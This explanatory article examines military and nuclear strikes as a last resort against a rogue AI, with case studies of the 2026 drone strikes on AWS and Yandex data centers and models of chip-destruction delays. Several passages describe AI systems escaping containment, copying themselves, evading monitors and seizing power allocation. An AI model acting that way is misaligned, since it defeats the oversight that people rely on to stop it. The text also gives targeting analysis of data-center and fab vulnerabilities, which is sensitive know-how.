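# Military and nuclear force as a last resort against a rogue AI

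## What a last resort against a rogue AI means

A last resort against a rogue AI would mean a government using military force to destroy the hardware the AI runs on, after every other attempt to stop it had failed. The weapons discussed range from conventional missiles aimed at one building to nuclear warheads detonated high above the ground. No government has used force for this purpose, and the idea appears mostly in emergency planning papers.

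A rogue AI is an AI system acting both outside human control and against human interests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a system also counts as rogue if it merely pursues goals that humans did not intend. Such a system can still stop when someone switches it off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment from control. An aligned system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Developers have control of a system if they can reliably predict and steer it. With good enough safeguards, they may have control of a misaligned system, in which case military force is unnecessary.

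The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control events from public information, notes that the term technically also covers a chatbot bypassing one of its own safety rules. The paper reports a three-part scale from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. A "deviation" causes harm too limited to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

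Force is a plausible last resort only in bounded cases, because nobody would bomb a data center over a deviation and a strict loss of control is by definition one that no bomb can reverse. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reaches much the same conclusion using the wording of Bengio and colleagues. If regaining control would be "extremely costly", a response plan is needed, but if it would be "impossible", the only thing to plan is how to prevent the case from arising. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that officials would most want to cut the power to a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify. Force therefore suits only a system that is dangerous enough to justify the damage and still weak enough for the damage to stop it. Nobody knows how wide that range is.

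Some kinds of loss of control would give a military nothing to attack. People might hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Or many systems might react to one another faster than anyone can follow, a problem that Gruetzemacher argues would end once someone disconnected them. A rogue AI is different, Gruetzemacher writes, because it "adapts and works against" the response.

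Experts disagree about whether such a system will ever exist. Some expect monitoring to catch the problem in time, and others think human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, but their evidence stops before December of that year. The German broadcaster DW reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, though it comes nowhere near justifying a missile strike.

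### Why anyone would bomb software

A modern AI model is, physically, a large file of numbers. Engineers call the numbers weights because each one sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple computing units. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the model does its job well. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training, which needs the most computing power, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

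Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the chips apply them to each input, and a single copy needs only a small fraction of the chips that training took. Anyone with the file of weights and enough compute (computing hardware, chiefly AI chips) can run the model. Companies keep these chips in data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers with heavy supplies of power and cooling. The chips come from factories called fabs.

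What bombing can achieve depends on whether the model is still being trained. Destroying the hardware halfway through training may prevent the model from ever existing. After training, the same attack removes one of the places where the model can run, but the model's file may already be somewhere else.

An AI's files need hardware to run on, electricity to power it, and a supply of new chips to replace those that fail or burn. A kinetic strike, meaning a physical attack with missiles, bombs or drones, can destroy all three, even though it cannot target the files themselves. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI would need to survive: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. In that analysis, a system needs all five to function globally, but some of them could be enough to keep it running in one region. Losing a data center might therefore prevent a rogue AI from functioning globally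 without shutting it down completely.

People can often turn off a rogue AI without military force. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) gives the common reaction as "can't we just turn it off?", but this may not always work. The big commercial models already run in several data centers at once, and a system trying to survive could copy itself to other servers before anyone acted. Axios describes the switches that companies are building instead. OpenAI has AI monitors that alert staff to dangerous behavior, and responders must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The software company Salesforce sells a product that cuts off the credentials an AI agent needs to work.

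These switches should be tried first, and force last. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by the damage they do. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data center, and a developer can often carry them out alone. In Class 1, governments shut down whole computing clusters or parts of the network. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of power and production over wide areas, which would likely disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher mentions nuclear weapons only in passing, as one conceivable way to create Class 2 conditions.

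A small conventional strike is hard to place in this scheme. Bombing one data center is a Class 0 measure in terms of the hardware it removes, but it is much more serious politically, especially if the data center is in another country.

### Two uses of force

A government might attack an AI that is already out of control, or it might launch a preventive strike on a human-run project that has not yet produced a dangerous system. People who write about "bombing the data centers" often shift between the two without distinguishing them. Probably the best-known proposal is preventive. In 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that states should be willing to bomb a data center that breaks an agreed halt to large training runs.

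The practical case for a preventive strike is that during training, the chips sit together in buildings that are hard to hide, and a finished model may not exist anywhere yet. (Training is less concentrated than it was, since developers have learned to spread it over several sites.) These advantages are gone once a system has escaped, so the argument for striking early is also a reason to doubt that striking late would work.

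Morally, though, a strike on an AI that is already loose is easier to justify than a preventive one. If an AI is killing people and nothing else has stopped it, a government can defend terrible collateral damage as the lesser evil. A preventive strike kills people now to avert something that may never happen, so it requires good evidence about a whole class of future systems. That evidence is thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of relevant behaviors, such as deceiving overseers and self-copying, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The review also covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it may well understate what newer ones can do. Even so, "weakly plausible" is a good reason to test and monitor AI systems but a poor reason to bomb a laboratory. A strike on a loose AI requires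 proof only about the system doing the harm.

The opponents also differ. A human project has a company and usually a state behind it, which can negotiate, back down or retaliate. A rogue AI may be running on machines whose owners want to get rid of it as much as the attacker does, and their government might consent to the strike.

### Six steps that must all succeed

Suppose a rogue AI does exist and a government is willing to use force. Six things then have to go right.

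Somebody has to notice the threat, which is hard even for a company with full access to its own systems. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times with 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors caught only eight of the 40 every time.

The government must then identify the source. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four crisis exercises at RAND, a US policy research institute, with players who included current and former officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody could tell the players who was behind it. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to mobilize around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, and blaming China for a rogue AI's attack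 would have turned their most useful partner into an enemy.

Next, leaders have to decide. Gruetzemacher would reserve the most destructive measures for cases where leaders have extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but concedes that they may not reach such confidence quickly. Players in the RAND exercises also found that the United States had no detailed plan to follow.

An order to use force against a rogue AI depends on command and control to get through, meaning the people, procedures and communications used to decide on, send and carry out military orders. Much of this runs on computers, which the AI might be able to interfere with.

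A strike must hit a target that would stop the AI, and cutting grid power might not be enough. Colgan and colleagues point out that in two recent events, data centers lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. They also list the difficulty of finding the right building. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, excluded kinetic strikes after an initial review because they would be hard to extend across the globe.

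Finally, a last resort must keep the system from coming back. Gruetzemacher rightly treats this as a separate task from containment. If a copy survives when a government restores power and networks, the government faces the same threat again with fewer means to fight it, and the system may have learned from the first attempt.

### What the odds look like

Some arithmetic helps here, with made-up numbers. Give each step an 80% chance of success and assume that the steps are independent, so that how one turns out has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six succeed is

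0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. At 90% per step the figure rises to 53%. To have an 80% chance overall, a government would need about 96% at every step. Perfecting a single step and leaving the rest at 80% gets it only from 26% to 33%, so money spent on better bombs alone buys rather little.

If any of the first four steps fails, no strike takes place. In the example, a strike goes ahead in 41% of cases (0.8⁴) and works in 26% of all cases. In the other 15%, the country suffers the damage from the strike and still faces the rogue AI. These figures leave out false alarms, in which a strike goes ahead although there is no rogue AI.

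The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the six steps are independent, since all six face the same opponent. A system clever enough to hide from its monitors is probably also better than average at confusing investigators and leaving copies behind. Suppose the system is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that responders succeed at each step 95% of the time against a weak one and 65% against a strong one. The average per step is still 80%, but the chance of succeeding at all six is 74% against the weak system and less than 8% against the strong one.

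Those average 41%, which is better than 26%. But the average overstates how well force would work as a last resort, because nearly all the successes are against weak systems, and gentler measures would have stopped most of those already. A government that is considering bombs is therefore probably facing a strong system. If off switches and network cuts stop nine in ten weak systems and two in ten strong ones, then eight in nine of the systems that get as far as the last resort are strong, and the chance that force succeeds drops to about 15%.

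An intelligent opponent can also choose which step to attack, and it needs to defeat only one. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of success and the opponent cuts one to 20%, the overall chance falls to about 7%. Each day that nobody notices the AI also gives its copies more time to spread, so late detection makes the strike itself less likely to work.

Dependence between the steps can also help the defenders. Reliable records of which chips are running which models would make it easier to identify the source, reach a decision and hit the right building. In a preventive strike, no rogue AI is yet working against any of these steps, and the opposition comes from people, who have air defenses and allies.

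## Bombing data centers and their power supply

Before 2026, people debating whether to bomb data centers to stop an AI had no real attack on a large commercial data center to study. In March of that year, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf, which according to The Intercept was the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. Neither attacker was trying to stop an AI, but the buildings depended on the same supplies that a rogue AI's data center would, and their owners have published a good deal about what failed and what was restored.

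### What keeps a data center running

An AI data center needs working chips, electricity, cooling and network links at the same time. The chips sit in tall metal cabinets called racks. A rack of ordinary processors draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat. If the cooling fails, chips overheat within minutes and shut themselves down, so a hall full of undamaged machines can stop working.

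Network links inside the building matter most during training, when the chips constantly exchange partial results and a break can halt the whole run. Once a model is acting in the world, links to the outside matter more, because without them it can still compute but cannot communicate with anyone outside the building.

Data center operators plan carefully for ordinary failures, with batteries to cover the first moments of a power cut and industrial generators to take over after that. They are less prepared for military attack. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, notes that the guards, fences and cameras at Amazon's sites are there to keep out intruders, not missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* attributes data centers' vulnerability to their size, their fixed location and the way the systems inside depend on one another.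 Data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet, and most stand above ground.

The largest AI sites are far bigger than that average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates, as of September 2026, that the largest one operating is Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 946 megawatts for its computers alone. A traditional data center may need upwards of 20 megawatts, according to the Modern War Institute, or as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes. Colossus 2 needs about 47 times that 20-megawatt figure. The Intercept describes an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana with 500,000 chips that Anthropic used in building its Claude models. Developers have announced campuses of several gigawatts.

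### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps attacked Amazon Web Services data centers with explosive drones. Iranian state television said the aim was to draw attention to the centers' role in supporting enemy armed forces, which can make a data center a lawful target. Drones hit two centers in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another came down near a center in Bahrain and damaged it.

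A near miss was enough to cause problems at a site. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

Amazon had designed its cloud to survive the loss of a building. Chan explains that the company groups its data centers into 39 regions, each with at least three "availability zones". The zones are set apart, but within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can take over another's work. In the UAE, the strikes knocked out two of three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the double loss unprecedented and says it broke standard recovery plans. If three equal zones share the work, losing one raises the load on each of the others by half, while losing two triples the load on the last.

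Outside the region, very little happened. Faulty software at AWS has caused outages around the world, but the disruption from the drones stayed local.

Repairs went worse than the first reports suggested. On March 3, AWS said recovery in the UAE was progressing. In April, a second zone failed in AWS's Bahrain region and took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that on September 15 AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

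According to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), AWS said that most of its customers in the UAE had already restarted in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. The strikes destroyed computing capacity and some customers' only copy of their files, but most of the activity continued elsewhere.

AWS needed six months to establish what it had permanently lost, even though it owns the buildings and can send engineers inside. A government that bombed data centers as a last resort, with only satellite pictures of the damage, would know much less about whether its strike had worked.

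### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

The strikes on Yandex show more clearly how such a network fails, because they came one at a time. Russian attacks had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September, and Kyiv described its strikes as a response in kind.

The first drones hit a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7. It caught fire, and Yandex shut it down. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company moved the work to its other data centers, which were running normally, but customers had trouble creating anything new. Connections to Yandex's network fell to about 70% of their usual level. Losing the site strained Yandex's backup arrangements, but they mostly worked.

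On October 9 a second attack disabled part of a site in Kaluga, and on October 11 a third shut down a site in Vladimir. By then Yandex had lost all or part of three of its six data centers, with a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). That is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode, and the company advised customers to arrange capacity with its competitors.

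Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* attributes this to a lack of spare capacity. Yandex had regularly practiced for a failure by switching off one of its six sites and shifting the load to the rest. If the six were equal in size, each of the other five had to carry 20% more during the exercise. Losing two sites and half of another would increase the load on the remaining capacity by about 71%, which was more than Yandex could handle. So the damage to users grew much faster than the number of sites hit.

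Most of the data survived. On November 10 Yandex said that it had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data, in a statement quoted in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The other 2.84% was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. By December 2, eight weeks after the first strike, users could again reach 99.99% of the files on Yandex's consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). The buildings will probably take longer, since Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* put the delivery time for replacement equipment at up to half a year.

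The strikes' effect on AI hardware is the detail most relevant to a rogue AI. The three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses to train its AI models. A week after the strikes, the Council on Foreign Relations expected a setback for Russian AI because the machines ran on American chips that Russia would struggle to replace. But The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that on October 26 Yandex said all three were unharmed and had already been moved. Each is a stand-alone cluster, and Yandex was setting them up at separate new sites, according to Govorit Moskva's *«Яндекс» объявил о перевозке своих суперкомпьютеров в новые места*.

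Yandex has an interest in reassuring investors and customers, so its statement warrants some caution. If it is accurate, Ukraine shut down the buildings but the AI chips survived. The machines were still offline on October 26, so the strikes kept them out of use for at least 15 days after the last attack.

Operators have also responded to being hit by adding protections. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has opened "secret availability zones" and now applies backup rules by default. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers. These are sensible precautions against drones, but they would also make it harder to bomb a rogue AI, because hidden or buried sites are harder to hit and automatic backups put more copies of data in more places.

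Neither case applies directly to a rogue AI. Amazon and Yandex had large staffs working to restore service, whereas a rogue AI might have nobody willing to repair its data center, so an outage could last much longer. On the other hand, a cloud company fails its customers as soon as it cannot carry the full load, while an AI that lost half its machines could keep operating by running fewer copies of itself or running more slowly.

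### Cutting the power instead

The least destructive way to stop a data center is to have someone switch it off, as happened at one UAE site during the Gulf attacks. TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes* describes how objects struck the site and started a fire, and the local fire department had both the mains supply and the generators shut off. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Because the local authority had people at the site, it could shut down a large commercial data center without having to destroy any machines.

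Unlike a bombing, an ordered power shutdown can be reversed if the alarm turns out to be false, leaves the hardware intact so investigators can find out what was running, and kills nobody directly. It requires staff who will obey and switches that the AI cannot override. A government can arrange both in advance at home, but not in a country that refuses to cooperate.

Attacking the power grid is a poor substitute for bombing the data centers themselves. Colgan and colleagues point out that backup power has already carried data centers through real grid failures. The very largest sites, however, could not run for long on stored fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 946 megawatts would need about 5.7 million liters a day, or more than 150 tanker trucks' worth, not counting cooling.

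But the biggest sites are also the most likely to generate their own power. The Modern War Institute describes a proposed campus in Utah with a dedicated gas pipeline feeding a nine-gigawatt power station. Blacking out the public grid would do little to a campus like that and would mainly hurt everyone else.

How long a blackout lasts depends on what is broken. In December 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine, and crews restored power within about six hours by operating switches manually. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, repairs took 27 days, although the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Wrecked power stations take even longer to repair. A Harvard team that visited Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that electricity output had fallen below 4% of its prewar level by the end of the bombing and had recovered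 to only about 20–25% by May.

Even a long bombing campaign may not cut off all power. By 2024, Ukraine had lost about two-thirds of its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter*, but the country kept going with rolling blackouts. In a similar shortage, a rogue AI with influence over the people or control systems that allocate electricity might get its own data centers supplied first.

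Losing grid power would disrupt hospitals and waterworks before it disrupted a well-supplied data center. In Iraq, the Harvard team found that water treatment and sewage pumping had broken down for lack of power, and reported epidemics of cholera, typhoid and gastroenteritis. Most hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries too, and hospitals cannot function properly without running water.

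Bombing a data center mainly harms its users, but there may be a great many of them. Ukraine hit data centers belonging to Yandex, whose cloud had about 64,000 customers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists problems with payments, taxis, food deliveries, an airport's online services and the continuous glucose monitoring that people with diabetes use. Some users could not access their money. The outages reached Kazakhstan, Armenia and Serbia. Far fewer people would depend on a site that only trains AI models, but many sites both train models and run services for customers, including two of those that Ukraine hit.

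A clean shutdown could in principle cause a blackout as well. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so when a huge consumer vanishes, power stations are suddenly producing too much and some may disconnect to avoid damage. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, reports that grid operators worry about this. In July 2024, data centers in Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid together after a fault on a power line, and operators kept the system stable. This is fairly reassuring because Colossus 2 uses less power than that, though several sites of its size going down at once would be harder to handle.

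### Could conventional strikes work worldwide?

Vermeer explains in a single footnote that the study leaves out conventional strikes because they lack global reach. It also leaves out cutting power to individual data centers because the effect would be too local. The study considers only measures the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and it assumes throughout that the AI has already spread around the globe or is about to.

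On that assumption, Vermeer is right. The Modern War Institute counts more than ten thousand data centers operating worldwide. Amazon alone has 39 regions with at least three zones each, or at least 117 zones. Iran's attacks crippled two regions, but the rest of Amazon's cloud kept running.

Counting buildings overstates the difficulty, however, because most data centers are small. The Modern War Institute expects data centers to add 100 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which it says will roughly double today's computing power. If so, the current total is somewhere near 100 gigawatts, and Colossus 2 accounts for about 1% of it. Its share of the most advanced AI chips must be considerably higher, since the total includes the servers of banks and retailers. A few dozen campuses may well hold most of the hardware suited to training the strongest models. In discussing nuclear weapons, Vermeer also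 treats all of one nation's data centers as a fairly small set of targets.

Whether that concentration helps depends on how much compute the AI needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 campuses hold 80% of the world's AI chips and a strike destroys them all. An AI that had been using every AI chip on Earth would lose four-fifths of its capacity. But if an AI needs only one in ten thousand of the chips that existed before the strike, the surviving 20% is still 2,000 times what it needs. Large strikes could therefore weaken an AI that depends on scale, perhaps severely, but might not stop one that needs little compute.

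If an attacker strikes 30 campuses and each strike independently has a 90% chance of success, the attacker can expect to destroy 27. That would severely disrupt a large training project. But the chance of destroying all 30 is only about 4%, so a plan that requires destroying every campus will almost certainly fail.

The United States and China have most of their data centers on their own soil, which the Modern War Institute expects to protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A government has little need for missiles against data centers in its own territory, because it can send engineers to turn off the power. It might need missiles against data centers abroad, but the other country could well respond as it would to any other attack. In most places where conventional strikes would be most useful, they could therefore start a war between nuclear powers.

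Vermeer's exclusion is reasonable for a study of global options, but it leaves out the case in which conventional force has the best chance, when a dangerous system has not yet spread.

### When the system runs at only one site

If an AI runs in only one data center, cutting the power stops it at once and erases whatever the chips held in working memory. But the AI's weights are also stored on drives, which keep their contents without electricity. Anyone who later restores the power or takes the drives could start the system again.

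Bombing may or may not destroy the drives. In Bahrain, AWS lost all the data that was stored only there. Yandex recovered nearly all of its customers' data, but its 97% figure includes customers with backups, so it is weak evidence of how often a sole copy survives. A government that wanted to be sure would have to send people into the building to find and secure the drives. That is much easier after a power cut than after a bombing, and there is hardly any reason to bomb a rogue AI confined to one site in a cooperative country. A strike becomes worth considering when nobody can reach the power switch in time or the people who control it refuse to use it.

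Another difficulty with a preventive strike on a human project is that the project's staff will want to start again. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training so that a crash does not erase months of work. If a copy is stored elsewhere, the strike destroys only the progress made since it was saved, and the main loss is the time it takes to find somewhere else to train. Yandex moved its supercomputers in about two weeks, but together they hold only a few thousand AI chips. A project that needed hundreds of thousands would have far fewer places to go, and most of those would already be in use for other developers' models.

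## How long destroying chips and chip factories would hold AI back

A country that lost most of its AI chips at once would have nowhere to move its projects and would have to wait for new chips. A 2026 quantitative model estimates how long the wait would be. The modeler wanted to test mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. In the model, the United States or China therefore strikes the other's chips preventively, to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The model doesn't include a rogue AI, so its results apply to one only in part.

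### What goes into the model

The modeler starts from the "effective compute" that a project needs to reach a milestone. Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a better training method halves the computation needed for the same result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include an AI better than human AI researchers and superintelligence.

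The next step is to project how much compute each country will have. In the projection, China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access. These shares are realistic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of global compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States.

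In the model, a country that loses chips also makes slower progress on software, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take chips. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

To estimate a delay, the modeler removes compute from the forecast on a chosen date and checks how much later the country reaches each milestone. The estimated delay depends on the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continue, and whether the government pools the surviving chips in one project.

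### Minimal, medium and maximal strikes

A minimal strike hits either the largest data centers or the supply chain, but not both. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's chips would delay superintelligence very little, because the industry adds more compute each year than the year before, and the new chips soon provide more compute than was lost.

Attacking the supply chain alone can cause a delay nearly ten times as long. The modeler counts at most about ten plants that make or package frontier chips, and estimates that losing them would probably remove over 90% of new compute for years. But this works best early on, because by the time there is clear evidence that powerful AI is close, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs.

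A medium strike hits both data centers and the supply chain. The maximum delay is not much longer, but the strike can be launched later and still be effective, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones.

In a maximal strike, the attacker destroys 90% of the chips and then 90% of the new chips that come online each month, indefinitely. This delays AI much more, but it also means bombing a nuclear power every month for years.

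The modeler estimates a delay of roughly one to five years, but no more than three in any scenario where the strike comes in the last year before superintelligence. A delay of several years requires hitting at least several dozen targets, many on the defender's mainland, and a single target may consist of several buildings that the attacker must destroy separately. The modeler considers this enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more sites to hit and forces less able to reach them. China also relies on chips imported from Nvidia, the leading American designer, so attacking the plants that make them would set back its own AI projects.

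### Pooling the surviving chips

A government can undo much of the damage by taking the surviving chips from their owners and giving them to its leading AI project. The modeler assumes that the government could transfer 90% of the surviving chips and of all later ones, and that the project would use them entirely for research. Under these assumptions, the transfer nearly cancels out a medium strike. After a minimal strike on the supply chain, the leading project could even end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might therefore speed it up.

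A leading AI project could have more chips after a strike than before it if it took over most of the surviving ones, because the leading projects use only a modest share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Suppose a project has 15% of its country's chips and a strike destroys 80% of the country's total. If the project then gets 90% of the surviving chips, it has 18% of the original total, which is more than it started with. The attacker would have to destroy over 83% of the country's chips to leave the project with fewer than before.

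Seizing the chips might be fairly simple in the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Using them for one training run would be harder, because chips at many sites take longer to exchange results.

Pooling also helps less as the leading projects grow. Even with pooling, a project that already had 60% of its country's chips would be worse off once a strike destroyed more than a third of the total. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a larger share over the next few years. China may pool its chips without waiting for an attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the government will build huge clusters so that at least one Chinese lab can nearly match the American ones. That lab would gain less from an emergency seizure of other chips, and its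 clusters would be easier to find.

### How far to trust the estimate

The model's most important assumption is that the attacked country keeps racing, with its government spending whatever it takes to keep to the original building schedule. The modeler concedes that strikes would frighten off investors and insurers. If private funding fell and the government did not replace it, the delay would be longer than the model indicates, perhaps much longer.

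The estimate also relies on a forecast that AI will greatly speed up its own development. When software improves very fast, a project needs fewer chips every month, so losing chips matters less. If software improves more slowly than forecast, a strike delays AI for longer. The range of one to five years is best read as a rough guide to the delay if a determined government rebuilds as fast as it can.

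The delay from bombing may also be less useful than its length suggests. The modeler expects the attacked country to move its projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence control and to concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. It would then put less effort into safety, and the two countries would find it harder to negotiate a halt.

### The recovery arithmetic

A simple calculation shows why destroying chip production has a more lasting effect than destroying chips. It assumes that the world's total stock of AI compute doubles every nine months, which is reasonable, though not certain, given Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI reports that the compute added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months.

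Set the stock at the moment of the strike to 1, and let G be the factor by which it would have grown since then if nobody had attacked. New production has then added G − 1. If the strike destroys 90% of the chips but no fabs, the stock is back at its old level when

0.1 + (G − 1) = 1

which gives G = 1.9. At one doubling every nine months, that takes about 8 months. If the strike also removes 90% of new production, the condition becomes

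0.1 + 0.1 × (G − 1) = 1

which gives G = 10 and takes about 30 months. The table shows how the wait changes with the share of chips destroyed.

| Share of chips destroyed | Months to recover if fabs survive | Months to recover if 90% of new production is also lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 23 |
| 90% | 8 | 30 |
| 99% | 9 | 31 |

If the chip factories survive, even destroying every AI chip in the world would set AI back nine months, because the industry would produce as much compute in that time as existed before the strike. Raising the share of chips destroyed from 90% to 99% would be very hard and would add only about a month to the delay.

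When the stock of chips regains its pre-strike level, it can still be well below where it would have been without the strike. If the fabs are intact, this gap closes quickly. The stock is 8 months behind when it regains its old level, about 3 months behind a year and a half after the strike, and less than a month behind after three years. If 90% of production is lost, the stock stays 30 months behind for as long as that production is missing.

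The two recovery times are fairly sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, the recovery times fall to about 6 and 23 months. If the stock doubled only once a year, they would rise to 11 and 40 months.

Eight months is closer to a minimum than a prediction, because the calculation leaves out the buildings and electricity that new chips need. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, built a financial model of data centers and found that getting power quickly matters more than energy costs or tax incentives. If a strike wrecked grid connections as well as chips, the replacement chips might sit unused until power was available.

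### Few fabs, and slow to replace

The supply of frontier chips is vulnerable. Each chip combines a logic part, which does the calculating, with stacks of very fast memory. A separate process called advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI lists only four main suppliers. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the finished chips as made almost entirely by one company in Taiwan.

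Other manufacturers could not easily fill the gap. Rißka, in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*, reported in June 2026 that TSMC expected to fall short of demand for years, and that neither Samsung nor Intel had expanded enough to help. However, Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, reported in July that Tesla had finished designing an AI chip for production at Samsung, several months after it finished the TSMC version. Tesla had planned to use Samsung, so a company that had designed its chip only for TSMC would probably need longer to switch.

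Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Much of the remaining logic goes into products such as phones and computers. A government determined to keep making AI chips could divert surviving logic production from those products, but it would have almost no packaging or memory to divert. A strike on logic fabs would also harm other companies, since about 88% of the production it destroyed would have been for customers other than those four designers.

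Nobody has ever had to rebuild a leading-edge fab after an attack, so the best comparison is with building a new one. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and had its first output there in 2025, with volume production later still, according to You On AI Field Guide's reference page *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC)*. A government might move faster in an emergency, but TSMC could draw on working plants and experienced engineers in Taiwan, and a strike might have destroyed those plants and killed those engineers. Several years therefore seems a fair estimate for rebuilding, as long as the companies that make the fabs' machines are unharmed.

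Governments can also cut off the supply of chips without bombing anything. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes shutting down particular chip factories and letting other countries verify the shutdown through satellite images and electricity monitoring. This requires the consent of whoever controls the factory, but it kills nobody and the owners can restart production later.

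### An AI that is already trained

These delays apply to an AI that somebody still has to build. A rogue AI already has its weights and needs compute only to run, so setting back the next training project by three years would not stop it.

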